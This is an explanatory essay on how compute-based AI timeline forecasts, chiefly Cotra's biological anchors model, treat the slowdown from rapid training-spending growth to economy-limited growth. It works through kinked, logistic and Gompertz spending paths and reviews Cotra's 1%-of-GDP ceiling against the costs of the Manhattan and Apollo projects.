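# How AI timeline models handle the slowdown from rapid spending growth to growth limited by the economy

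## Why spending is an input to AI timelines, and why its growth must slow

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. One influential group of these forecasts is based on computing power. Training a modern AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, which cost money to use, and systems trained with more computation have tended to perform better. A forecaster who thinks an ability requires a certain amount of computation can therefore estimate when AI will reach it by estimating when a developer could pay for that much computation.

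An AI timeline forecast depends on a spending path, which is the assumed spending for each year from the present to the end of the forecast. Most forecasters assume that spending grows rapidly for some years (the rapid phase) and then only as fast as the economy (the economy-limited phase). The switch point is the date when the second phase begins.

### From a compute requirement to a date

The best-known model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI with an impact at least as profound as the industrial revolution's. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, summarizes her argument in two parts, which are how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods and when somebody could afford that much. Cotra estimated the computation through several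 analogies with the brain. The median estimates range from about 10^28 operations, if training resembles a human childhood, to about 10^41, if it resembles the whole evolution of nervous systems. She based her estimate of when this would become affordable on cheaper computation, better algorithms and bigger budgets.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky describes the method as forecasting the year when AI developers will be able to afford the necessary training, as its cost falls and the amount they can spend rises. In 2021, Karnofsky put the cost of training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

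All this assumes that computing power is the bottleneck, and Karnofsky concedes that it may not be. A developer also needs researchers, experiments and some way of giving the system a huge number of attempts at the task, which could prove prohibitively difficult. Alternatively, someone may find a much more efficient way to train, and then the money would suffice earlier than the model implies. The model still needs a spending path, but both possibilities affect how much confidence its date deserves.

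An identity holds the affordability half of the model together:

effective compute = training spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Training spending is the cost of computing for one model's final training run. Computation per dollar is the number of operations a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much each operation achieves compared with an operation using the methods of some base year. The three terms are multiplied together, so their yearly growth factors multiply too.

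Suppose that spending triples each year, computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.38 a year, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years. The rate for computation per dollar is the one that Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used for chips in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (0.14 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, a year). The rate for algorithms is the middle of Cotra's range. Now suppose that spending growth slows to 3% a year, matching the growth of the economy, while the other two rates stay the same.

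| Yearly growth factor | Rapid phase | Economy-limited phase |
|---|---|---|
| Training spending | 3.00 | 1.03 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Effective compute | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Years to gain a factor of ten | 1.4 | 3.7 |

Effective compute keeps growing after the switch, but at well under half the earlier pace. The size of the slowdown depends on the other two factors. It would be much milder if algorithmic efficiency also tripled every year, with a tenfold gain taking 0.9 years before the switch and 1.6 years after it. The table also treats the three factors as independent, which understates the slowdown, because finding better algorithms takes experiments that also require spending on compute.

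### How long a budget can outrun the economy

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of the final training run for xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million. That is about one part in 200,000 of annual world output, which is somewhat above $100 trillion and is rounded down to that figure here. If the budget triples each year while output grows 3%, the budget's share of output multiplies by about 2.9 (3 ÷ 1.03) each year.

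After seven years the run costs $1.1 trillion, and a few weeks later its cost passes 1% of world output. After eleven years it costs $89 trillion, when world output is $138 trillion, and before the end of the twelfth year it costs more than the world produces. Counting from 2025, the cost passes 1% of world output in 2032 and 100% in 2036.

Plausible changes to the assumptions don't keep the trend going for long. If spending grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, it reaches the two marks after 9 and 14 years. A starting budget ten times smaller adds only about two years. The trend could last much longer only if the economy itself grew much faster, which some modellers expect advanced AI to bring about. Spending growth would then be fast even in the economy-limited phase.

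A model's ceiling is the largest share of output that it allows developers to spend. It has to be well below 100%, since people also need food and houses. Cotra set hers at 1% of the largest country's output. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), total capital expenditure on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of world output and 3% of that of the United States. Whether spending has seven years left to grow before it reaches the ceiling, or none, depends on what one counts as spending.

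### Three measures of spending

The narrowest measure of spending is training spending, which covers only the final training run. R&D compute spending is wider, covering a developer's yearly cost of computing for experiments and training but not for serving users. The widest measure is capital expenditure, which is what companies across the industry pay for long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply.

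Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion. It used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released made up perhaps a tenth of the total, but that estimate is loose. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, Epoch AI multiplied ranges for the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000), the duration (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price per chip ($1.50 to $3). The lowest values give a cost of $130 million and the highest almost $1.2 billion, though errors seldom all point the same way.

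Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual in spending so little of its R&D compute money on final training runs. They looked at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute costs when they went public. They estimated the operations in each released model's final run and converted them into dollars using assumed chip utilisation and rental prices. By this estimate, final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12% without that model's family. The sample is small, but final runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies.

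Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed a smaller gap, with total computation for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. Both estimates can be right, because theirs covers the development of one model, while a company's yearly budget also pays for basic research and unreleased models. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer operations. A forecaster who puts a company's R&D budget into a formula meant for single runs may start with a value ten times too high.

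In 2025 the measures diverged. OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less computation in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released months earlier, so the first measure fell for OpenAI. Yet OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. The combined capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle reached nearly half a trillion dollars that year, having grown about 70% a year since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. In June 2026 the five companies were still on the course Epoch AI had projected, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

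A jump in algorithmic efficiency, the third term of the identity, partly explains how OpenAI could spend less on training GPT-5 without a loss of ability. Developers first pre-train a model on a vast body of data and then post-train it for particular skills. Epoch AI roughly estimates, from limited data, that new post-training techniques for step-by-step reasoning let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training from around September 2024. OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, applied these techniques to a smaller model because scaling them up to the size of GPT-4.5 would have needed more time and experiments. Grok 4, also from 2025, was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's 2026 figures, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so 2025 was not a slow year for the frontier as a whole.

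Capital expenditure kept climbing because it pays for several years of future computing and for all uses of it, including the systems that choose advertisements and videos. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half.

These shares matter for the slowdown because each measure can outgrow the next one up only by taking a larger share of it. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent at least $1.20 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion a year later, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The industry's capital expenditure grew by much less than fivefold. If the two leading developers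 held 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled their own each year while the total tripled, they would double their share in about two and a half years and hold some 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry. Epoch AI estimates that to keep quadrupling, they would need capital expenditure to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A developer's computing growth could therefore slow some time before the cost of any single training run comes near 1% of world output.

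### Amortised cost and purchase cost

The cost of a single training run can be measured in two ways. The purchase cost is the price of all the hardware the run occupies, while the amortised cost counts only the share of the hardware's life that the run uses up. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and that the amortised cost of the run, including energy, was $40 million.

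They worked out the amortised hardware cost by supposing that chips lose value as better ones appear, at the rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly loss of value in this approximation. A 90-day run on brand-new chips uses up about 8% of their price. Chips that have been on the market for a year start at 72% of their original price, so the same run costs proportionally less.

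Choosing between amortised cost and purchase cost hardly affects the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues found that amortised cost grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 to 2023, and purchase cost 2.5 times. If amortised cost kept growing at that rate, they expected a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. Grok 4 had reached about half that cost by 2025. The choice does affect the starting level of spending. If a budget triples every year, a twentyfold difference in its starting level changes the date it reaches a fixed ceiling by almost three years.

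A ceiling on amortised cost allows a far larger training run than the same percentage ceiling on hardware purchases. If a final training run had an amortised cost of 1% of a year's world output, its hardware would have cost 20% of a year's output to buy, assuming GPT-4's ratio of purchase price to amortised cost. Developers would spread the purchases over several years and use the chips for other work afterwards, but all the chips would have to be built before the run.

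### More chips, longer runs, better chips

How much of the past growth was really spending? Epoch AI split the training computation of frontier models since 2018 into three factors, fitted an exponential trend to each, and compared their logarithms, since factors that multiply have logarithms that add. Epoch AI's median estimates are these, with the shares worked out from the medians:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
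|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three medians multiply to only 3.6 because developers disclose different facts about different models. Among models with all three values on record, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year, close to the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly. The ranking is fairly robust. When the sample includes only the five largest models of each period instead of the ten largest, the share attributed to the number of chips rises to 48%. Chips may also have spent less time idle, but the evidence for this is limited and the effect is small.

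The first two factors together make chip-hours, which developers pay for. Chip-hours grew about 2.6 times a year, near the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues found in dollars, and account for nearly three quarters of the growth in training computation. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise attributes most of that growth since 2010 to increased spending. The computing trend is therefore difficult to extrapolate, because most of it comes from growth in spending, which must slow.

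Training compute has grown partly through longer training runs, and this source of growth may soon slow. Longer runs raise a model's amortised cost but not the purchase cost of its hardware, so developers have been able to use more compute without buying more chips. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. To keep compute growing at the same pace after that, developers would have to multiply their number of chips by 2.6 a year instead of 1.7, which would make purchase costs rise faster.

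Growth in training computation has slowed before. Epoch AI found, in data up to May 2024, that growth at the frontier slowed to about 4.2 times a year around 2018. One possible reason is that developers had until then been using small clusters and could expand cheaply, though Epoch AI is not confident of this. Its 2026 figures put growth for frontier language models at about 5 times a year since 2020. The slowdown around 2018 can be explained without the limits of the world economy, and the same may be true of the next one.

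Anyone who builds or relies on a spending path has to decide what determines when rapid growth gives way to slower growth: spending's share of economic output, the time it takes to build, or investors' willingness to keep funding it. A second question is how much that choice changes the projected date of advanced AI, given the rest of the model. A third is how well the earliest paths match the several years of actual spending since they were made.

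## A sharp switch and a gradual one: the arithmetic of the two paths

A forecaster can describe a spending path with five numbers: current spending, its growth rate, the size of the economy, the economy's growth rate and the ceiling on spending. These determine the switch point. The forecaster must also decide whether rapid growth ends abruptly at the ceiling or slows gradually before it, but this choice usually matters much less than the numbers.

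### The kinked path

The simplest path grows at one constant rate until it hits the ceiling and then follows the ceiling. Let S₀ be training spending at the start, Y₀ economic output at the start, and φ the ceiling as a share of output. Spending after t years is then

S(t) = min(S₀·e^(rt), φ·Y₀·e^(gt))

Here r and g are the growth rates of spending and of the economy, each written as the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Spending that grows 2.5 times a year has r = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.916, and an economy that grows 3% a year has g = ln 1.03 ≈ 0.030. The first expression in the brackets is what developers would spend without a ceiling. The second is the ceiling, which rises as the economy grows. Actual spending is the smaller of the two.

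The switch point t* is the moment when the two expressions are equal. Setting S₀·e^(rt*) equal to φ·Y₀·e^(gt*), dividing and taking logarithms gives

t* = ln(φY₀/S₀) / (r − g)

The top of the fraction measures how far spending starts below the ceiling, and the bottom measures how much faster spending grows than the economy. The formula applies only if spending starts below the ceiling and grows faster than the economy.

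Suppose that the largest training run costs $1 billion at the start of 2025, that output is $30 trillion (roughly the size of the United States economy), that the ceiling is 1% of output, and that the economy grows 3% a year. The ceiling is $300 billion in 2025, so spending as a share of output has to rise by a factor of 300 to reach it. The table gives the switch point for two rates of spending growth and shows the effect of a ceiling ten times higher. The slower rate is the one Cotra assumed from 2025. Dates are in decimal years, so 2031.4 is about five months into 2031.

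| Spending growth | Switch with a 1% ceiling | Switch with a 10% ceiling | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 2031.4 | 2034.0 | 2.6 |
| Doubling every two years | 2043.0 | 2050.3 | 7.3 |

A training run at the 1% ceiling costs about $363 billion when the faster path switches and $511 billion when the slower one does, because the economy has had longer to grow by then.

The growth rate of spending moves the switch by more than eleven years here, while a tenfold change in the ceiling moves it by less than three on the faster path, because the ceiling enters the formula only through its logarithm. Raising the ceiling tenfold adds ln 10/(r − g) years, whatever its initial value. The starting level also enters through its logarithm, and halving it delays the faster path's switch by 0.8 years. The economy's growth rate has little effect when spending grows much faster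 than the economy. Raising it from 3% to 6% a year delays the faster path's switch by about eleven weeks, but delays the slower path's by 1.8 years because spending on that path outgrows the economy by a smaller margin.

A growth rate of 2.5 times a year is within the range that researchers have measured, though the latest figure is higher. Cottier and colleagues checked their estimate of 2.4 times a year by pricing the same training runs at historical cloud rental rates, and found growth of 2.6 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.2. In the example, the switch comes in 2033 at the bottom of that interval and in 2030 at the top. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now gives 3.5 times a year, which would move the switch to late 2029.

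Some forecasters choose the date and height of the kink directly. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the purchase cost of the largest training cluster grows about threefold a year to $200 billion in 2030, then 20% a year. The slower rate reflects limits on power and chip supply. The path has the same sharp corner, but the formula for t* doesn't apply to a path chosen this way, though the later arithmetic of delays does.

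### Rounding off the corner

A kink is an odd thing to predict. It has developers multiplying their budgets by 2.5 a year right up to the ceiling and then, overnight, settling for 3%. A logistic path is more natural, because its growth fades as spending nears the ceiling. For a fair comparison it needs the same ceiling and the same early growth as the kinked path. Writing k for r − g, the rate at which spending gains on the economy, the logistic path for spending's share of output is

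s(t) = φ / (1 + e^(−k(t − t*)))

Multiplying s(t) by output gives spending in dollars. Long before t*, the share grows at the rate k, just as on the kinked path, and long after t*, it settles at φ. In the example, this path starts only about 0.3% below $1 billion.

How far can the two paths drift apart? Let u be the share of output that spending would take if there were no ceiling, so that u = (S₀/Y₀)·e^(kt). At the switch point u equals φ, and so e^(−k(t − t*)) is the same as φ/u. Substituting this into the logistic formula gives

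logistic share = φu / (φ + u)

The kinked share is simply the smaller of φ and u. Dividing it by the logistic share gives

kinked share ÷ logistic share = 1 + (smaller of φ and u) ÷ (larger of φ and u)

The last fraction is at most one, and it equals one only at the switch point, where u = φ. The logistic path is therefore always at least half the kinked path, for any ceiling, starting budget and growth rate.

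The gap lasts longer when spending grows more slowly. If spending grows 2.5 times a year, the logistic path is a factor of 1.4 below the kinked one a year before or after the switch, and a factor of 1.07 below it three years away. If spending doubles every two years, the gap is still a factor of 1.4 three years from the switch.

Other ways of rounding the corner give much the same answer. Epoch AI built a gradual switch into its 2023 Direct Approach model, which estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI. The model projects spending v as if there were no limit, takes a limit l equal to some share of world output, and replaces v with

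κ(v, l) = l·(1 − e^(−v/l))

The gradual path is almost exactly v when v is small compared with l, and almost exactly l when v is large. The gap between it and the kinked path is widest at the switch point, where v = l. There the gradual path is at 63% of l, a factor of 1.58 below the kinked path. The same model draws its ceiling from a distribution whose middle 80% runs from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, a factor of more than 100. In the $1 billion example, a change of that size in the ceiling would move the switch by over five years. A forecaster who has time to argue about only the ceiling or the shape of the switch should therefore choose the ceiling.

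### A path that slows from the start

The factor of two depends on growth staying close to its early rate until spending is near the ceiling. Not every S-shaped curve does this. On a Gompertz curve, named after the nineteenth-century actuary Benjamin Gompertz, the growth rate starts to fall at once and keeps falling by the same proportion every year. If it has the same starting point, ceiling and initial growth as the kinked path, spending's share of output is

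s(t) = φ·(s₀/φ)^(e^(−t/t*))

where s₀ = S₀/Y₀ is the share at the start and t* is still the switch point of the kinked path. The share's growth rate is k at the start and k·e^(−t/t*) after t years.

After three years in the example, spending is growing by a factor of 1.8 a year on the Gompertz path and 2.4 on the logistic path. At the kinked path's switch point, the Gompertz path is below the kinked path by a factor of (φ/s₀)^(1/e), which is 300^0.368, or about 8. Unlike the logistic path's factor of two, this factor depends on how far spending has to climb, and it would be 19 with a 10% ceiling.

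The next table shows the factor by which each gradual path lies below the kinked one when spending initially grows 2.5-fold a year and the ceiling is 1%.

| Gradual path | Three years before the switch | At the switch | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.07 | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| Epoch AI's formula | 1.04 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Gompertz | 1.98 | 8.15 | 3.73 |

"Gradual" can mean two different things. One forecaster may think that developers will ease off as they approach the most the economy can support, which gives a path close to the kinked one in all but the last few years. Another may think that each further multiplication of the budget is already harder than the last, because building takes time or investors get nervous, and so expect less spending long before it nears the ceiling. Several years of data could in principle distinguish the second view from the first, since the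 Gompertz path is already 1.7 times lower after three years. The same data could not distinguish a logistic path from a kinked one, or show where the ceiling of either lies.

### From spending to dates

Turning a spending path into dates also requires growth rates for the other two terms of effective compute. The example assumes that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 10.1 a year before the switch (2.5 × 1.35 × 3) and 4.2 a year after it (1.03 × 1.35 × 3). The first rate is close to the 10.7 given in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's model. That figure combines a 3.6-fold yearly increase in computation with a 3.0-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency.

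In the example, effective compute grows by 1.005 orders of magnitude a year before the switch and 0.620 a year after it. The switch comes 6.4 years in, when effective compute has grown by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

An advanced AI system might require 6, 9 or 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training run had at the start of 2025. The table shows when each requirement would be met, first without a ceiling and then on the kinked path. The last two columns also use the kinked path but assume that algorithmic progress halves at the switch, from 0.48 orders of magnitude a year to 0.24, so that efficiency multiplies by about 1.7 a year instead of 3. Delays are relative to the path without a ceiling and were calculated before rounding.

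| Orders of magnitude required | Date with no ceiling | Date on the kinked path | Delay in years | Date if algorithmic progress also halves | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2031.0 | 2031.0 | 0 | 2031.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 2034.0 | 2035.5 | 1.6 | 2038.1 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 2036.9 | 2040.4 | 3.4 | 2045.9 | 9.0 |

A switch matters only for requirements that developers have not met before it. The first requirement falls about five months before the switch, so the ceiling does nothing to it. For the others, the delay depends on how much of the climb is left at the switch:

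delay = (orders of magnitude still missing at the switch) × (1/0.620 − 1/1.005)

The second bracket comes to 0.62 years, so each missing order of magnitude adds a little over seven months. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the whole spending path and still disagree about whether the slowdown is important. If one thinks that advanced AI needs a millionfold increase over 2025 and the other thinks it needs a trillionfold increase, only the second has to take the slowdown into account.

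These delays are measured against a path that nobody could follow for long. Without a ceiling, meeting the second requirement would take a training run costing $3.6 trillion, or 9% of output. The third would take $56 trillion, more than the whole economy produces in a year. The column of dates without a ceiling is useful for comparison, but its last entry is not a realistic forecast.

Raising the ceiling delays the switch by more than it brings forward the dates when developers meet the requirements. A tenfold increase, to 10% of output, delays the switch by 2.6 years, to 2034.0. Developers have just met the second requirement by then, so its delay disappears. The delay to the third falls by 1.6 years, from 3.4 to 1.8. This is because the higher ceiling lets developers spend ten times as much in the economy-limited phase, and better chips and algorithms, with a little economic growth, would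 have taken 1.6 years to provide the same gain.

The shape of the path matters even less. Replacing the kinked path with the logistic one delays the first requirement by three months and the second by about a week. The longest possible delay is four and a half months, for a requirement that falls exactly at the switch point. The Gompertz path delays the three requirements by 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 years compared with the kinked path, and by 1.2 years at worst. An eightfold shortfall in spending causes such a short delay because everything else in the example is growing so fast. If effective compute grows by a factor of only 1.9 a year after the switch, as it did with the slower algorithmic progress in the earlier table of growth factors, a twofold shortfall could delay a requirement by up to 1.1 years.

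Faster spending growth can lengthen the delay while still bringing the date forward, so a long delay doesn't by itself imply a late date. With the latest rates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, 3.5 times a year for training costs and 1.49 for chip performance per dollar, the second requirement is met in 2034.8 instead of 2035.5, but its delay rises from 1.6 years to 2.3. The delay is longer because spending reaches the ceiling sooner, with more growth still needed to meet the requirement, and because the path without a ceiling would have been faster still.

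### How much the algorithms carry

Algorithmic progress is the least certain rate in the example. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year for existing estimates. At 1.8, developers are only 5.0 orders of magnitude above the 2025 level when the switch comes, and the switch delays reaching the required nine orders by 4.9 years. At 5.3, they are 8.1 orders above it, and the delay is 0.3 years. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore affects the delay more than the shape of the spending path or a tenfold change in its ceiling does.

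That calculation still treats algorithmic progress as independent of spending. If algorithmic progress depends on costly experiments, the switch slows two of the three terms. The last two columns of the table above show that when algorithmic progress is halved, each order of magnitude still missing at the switch adds a delay of 1.6 years instead of 0.62.

Halving is an arbitrary choice, and the dependence could be stronger. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth of computation for experiments. If spending on experiments grows in step with training spending, this rule cuts algorithmic progress in the example to 27% of its earlier rate after the switch, because the growth of computation falls from 0.53 orders of magnitude a year to 0.14. The delays to the second and third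 requirements then become 6.8 and 14.8 years, and the third date moves from 2040 to late 2051. The paper's forecasts of the length of task that AI systems can complete show the same pattern. Delays are longer for longer tasks and stricter standards of reliability, because more of the time needed to reach them falls in the slow phase.

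## Cotra's 2020 path: a billion dollars in 2025, then 1% of GDP

The spending path in Cotra's 2020 report has three phases, one more than the simple kinked path. Spending on the most expensive training run first doubles about every six months, reaching $1 billion in 2025. It then doubles about every two years, reaching $100 billion in 2040. Finally, it reaches a ceiling of 1% of the GDP (gross domestic product, or yearly output) of the largest national economy. Cotra assumes this GDP will grow 3% a year. Amounts are in 2020 dollars.

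| Phase | Yearly growth factor | Cotra's reason for the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | 4 | Recent growth in spending, and the budgets of companies such as Google |
| 2025 to the ceiling | 1.41 | What one company could raise by 2040 |
| At the ceiling | 1.03 | Growth of the largest economy |

The growth rate of spending falls by 0.45 orders of magnitude a year in 2025, but by only 0.14 when spending reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP. If spending had kept doubling every six months, it would have reached that ceiling in early 2029. The slower growth after 2025, which delays this by more than a decade, is based on Cotra's judgement of how much money a company could find, not on the size of the economy.

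### The first billion

Cotra started from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, which she estimated took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train. She guessed that the largest unreleased training run was already two to eight times bigger and cost $2 million to $8 million, which implies that AlphaStar cost about $1 million. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes the relevant passages of her report. To grow from $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to double every six months, or every seven to nine months if it started from her guess about unreleased runs.

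She also forecast that a single run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and at least $80 million by the end of 2021. At that pace the cost would have passed $1 billion in late 2023, so her forecast for 2025 left some room for delay.

Cotra thought that excitement about deep learning would let several companies pay for runs costing "a few hundred million dollars" without much revenue to show for them. This argument supports her conservative forecast of $300 million better than her forecast of $1 billion. The Grok 4 run of 2025, at about $500 million, fell between the two. Cotra was forecasting when a developer would complete a $1 billion run, whether or not it published the result, so the absence of a published model doesn't quite show that the forecast failed.

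### From one billion to a hundred

For 2040 Cotra asked what an AI company would be willing and able to spend if it had already paid for a $1 billion run and now had the chance to train a transformative model. Her answer goes in steps:

1. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each. Any of them could deploy tens of billions fairly quickly if a few leaders agreed.
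2. The market value of a large technology company was about ten times its cash, or close to $1 trillion. A company could perhaps borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for one risky venture, which adds $100 billion to $500 billion.
3. If AI kept progressing, these companies would grow as a share of the economy and could raise still more. One of them could therefore spend hundreds of billions on a project by about 2040.
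4. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for the final run. That leaves about $100 billion for the final run.

The premises allow a wide range of answers. A company that borrowed $100 billion and spent ten times as much on the project as on its final run would have $10 billion for the run. One that borrowed $500 billion, added $100 billion in cash and spent only twice as much on the project as on the run would have $300 billion. Spending would have to double every 4.5 years to reach the lower figure by 2040, and every 1.8 years to reach the higher one. Cotra's $100 billion is towards the top of the range, but the range is based on 2019 market values, so the third step gives her a reason to lean that way.

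The first three steps have held up well. The five large technology companies spent an average of almost $100 billion each on capital expenditure in 2025. Only part of that was for AI research, but it makes the guess of "hundreds of billions" for one company by 2040 look modest.

The ratio in the fourth step is less certain. Cotra believed that projects in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times their final runs, and expected the ratio to fall because waste becomes more expensive as runs grow. The shares that Denain and Wu found imply yearly R&D compute budgets of 4 to 10 times the cost of final runs, excluding salaries. The ratio for a single project should be lower, but those figures are not evidence that it has fallen to two.

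Cotra also assumes that the company can see a transformative model within reach. This is reasonable for the run that produces such a model, which is the run her model tries to date, but the company must first pay for a series of smaller runs with a much less certain payoff. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, told Fortune (2024) that before anyone spends 1% of GDP on one run, "the capabilities need to be quite good." If the budget for each run depends on how well the previous model performs, disappointing models could slow spending well before 2040, however much a company could in principle borrow.

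### When the path reaches the ceiling

Cotra described the doubling time after 2025 as "about two years", but her two dollar figures imply a longer one. A hundredfold increase over 15 years is 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.26 years. Hadshar gives the doubling time in Cotra's model as 2.5 years.

These differences move the switch point by several years. The United States produced about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3% growth its output in 2025 would be about $24 trillion in 2020 dollars, and the ceiling would be $243 billion, or 243 times Cotra's spending for that year. The kinked-path formula then gives these results:

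| Doubling time after 2025 | Cost of the largest run in 2040 | Switch point | Cost at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $181 billion | 2042.3 | $406 billion |
| 2.26 years | $100 billion | 2044.8 | $437 billion |
| 2.5 years | $64 billion | 2047.2 | $469 billion |

The earlier example with two-year doubling switched slightly later, in 2043.0, because it used an economy of $30 trillion.

Hadshar's account leaves open whether growth stops sharply at the ceiling or fades as spending approaches it. It describes a doubling time that lengthens until spending hits the cap, and the model's input is labelled the doubling time "at start of period", both of which suggest a gradual slowdown. But Cotra reviewed the post and confirmed that it made sense to treat the 2.5 years as the doubling time from 2025 onwards, which suggests a constant growth rate until the cap. The dollar figures are weak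 evidence for a gradual slowdown. With a two-year doubling time at the start, a logistic path reaches $123 billion in 2040, nearer to Cotra's $100 billion than the $181 billion reached at a constant rate, but she may have rounded a doubling time of 2.26 years down to two.

As in the earlier example, the choice of path has little effect on the dates. Suppose that computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency both double every two and a half years, which is Cotra's rate for the first and within her range for the second. Effective compute then grows by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year before the switch, while spending doubles every two years, and by 0.25 a year after it. At these rates, replacing the kinked path with the logistic one delays the date when a compute requirement is met by about a year at most. For a requirement that the kinked path meets in 2050, the delay is less than two months.

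The ceiling itself has a larger but still modest effect. Without it, developers would meet the same 2050 requirement in 2047. With the slower doubling time of 2.5 years, removing the ceiling brings the date forward by only ten months, because spending reaches the ceiling less than three years before 2050.

### The Manhattan and Apollo projects as a ceiling

Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run could reach about 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She based this on two American megaprojects. By her estimates, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, averaging 0.34% a year. The Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon, cost about 3.6% of a year's GDP over its four peak years, averaging 0.9% a year.

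Both of her percentages look too high. Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost?* puts the project's total cost at $1.889 billion, and American GDP at $166 billion in 1942 and $228 billion in 1945. The project therefore cost 1.1% of 1942 GDP, or 0.8% of 1945 GDP. For it to have cost 1.7%, GDP would have had to be about $111 billion, which is lower than in any year from 1942 to 1946.

Budget historians disagree on Apollo's total cost. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, reports that NASA told Congress in 1973 that it was $25.4 billion, while more detailed data add up to $19.4 billion. US GDP in the mid-1960s was roughly $750 billion a year, and 3.6% of that is $27 billion, more than either total. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP in a year for the Manhattan Project and about 0.8% for NASA during Apollo, so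 four years of either could add up to at most 3.2%.

These corrections barely change the forecast. If the ceiling were 0.8% of GDP instead of 1%, spending that doubles every two years would reach it about eight months sooner, and developers would meet later requirements after a delay of about five months. With a ceiling of 0.4%, the switch to slower spending growth would come in 2039, and the delay would be about a year and a half.

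A larger problem is that Cotra compares the cost of one training run with the cost of entire projects. The Manhattan and Apollo figures include wages, buildings and failed designs, while her 1% covers only the computing for the final run. She estimates that the project around that run costs 2 to 10 times as much, so a run at the ceiling would require a project costing 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The low end is less than Apollo cost over its peak years, and the high end is about three times as much. If a project cost 3.2% of GDP, as much as Apollo could have cost over those years, the final run would get 1.6% of GDP at a ratio of two and 0.32% at a ratio of ten. The precedents can therefore support a ceiling of 1%, but only for a developer that wastes very little on the way to the final run. A ceiling of 0.32% delays later requirements by about two years.

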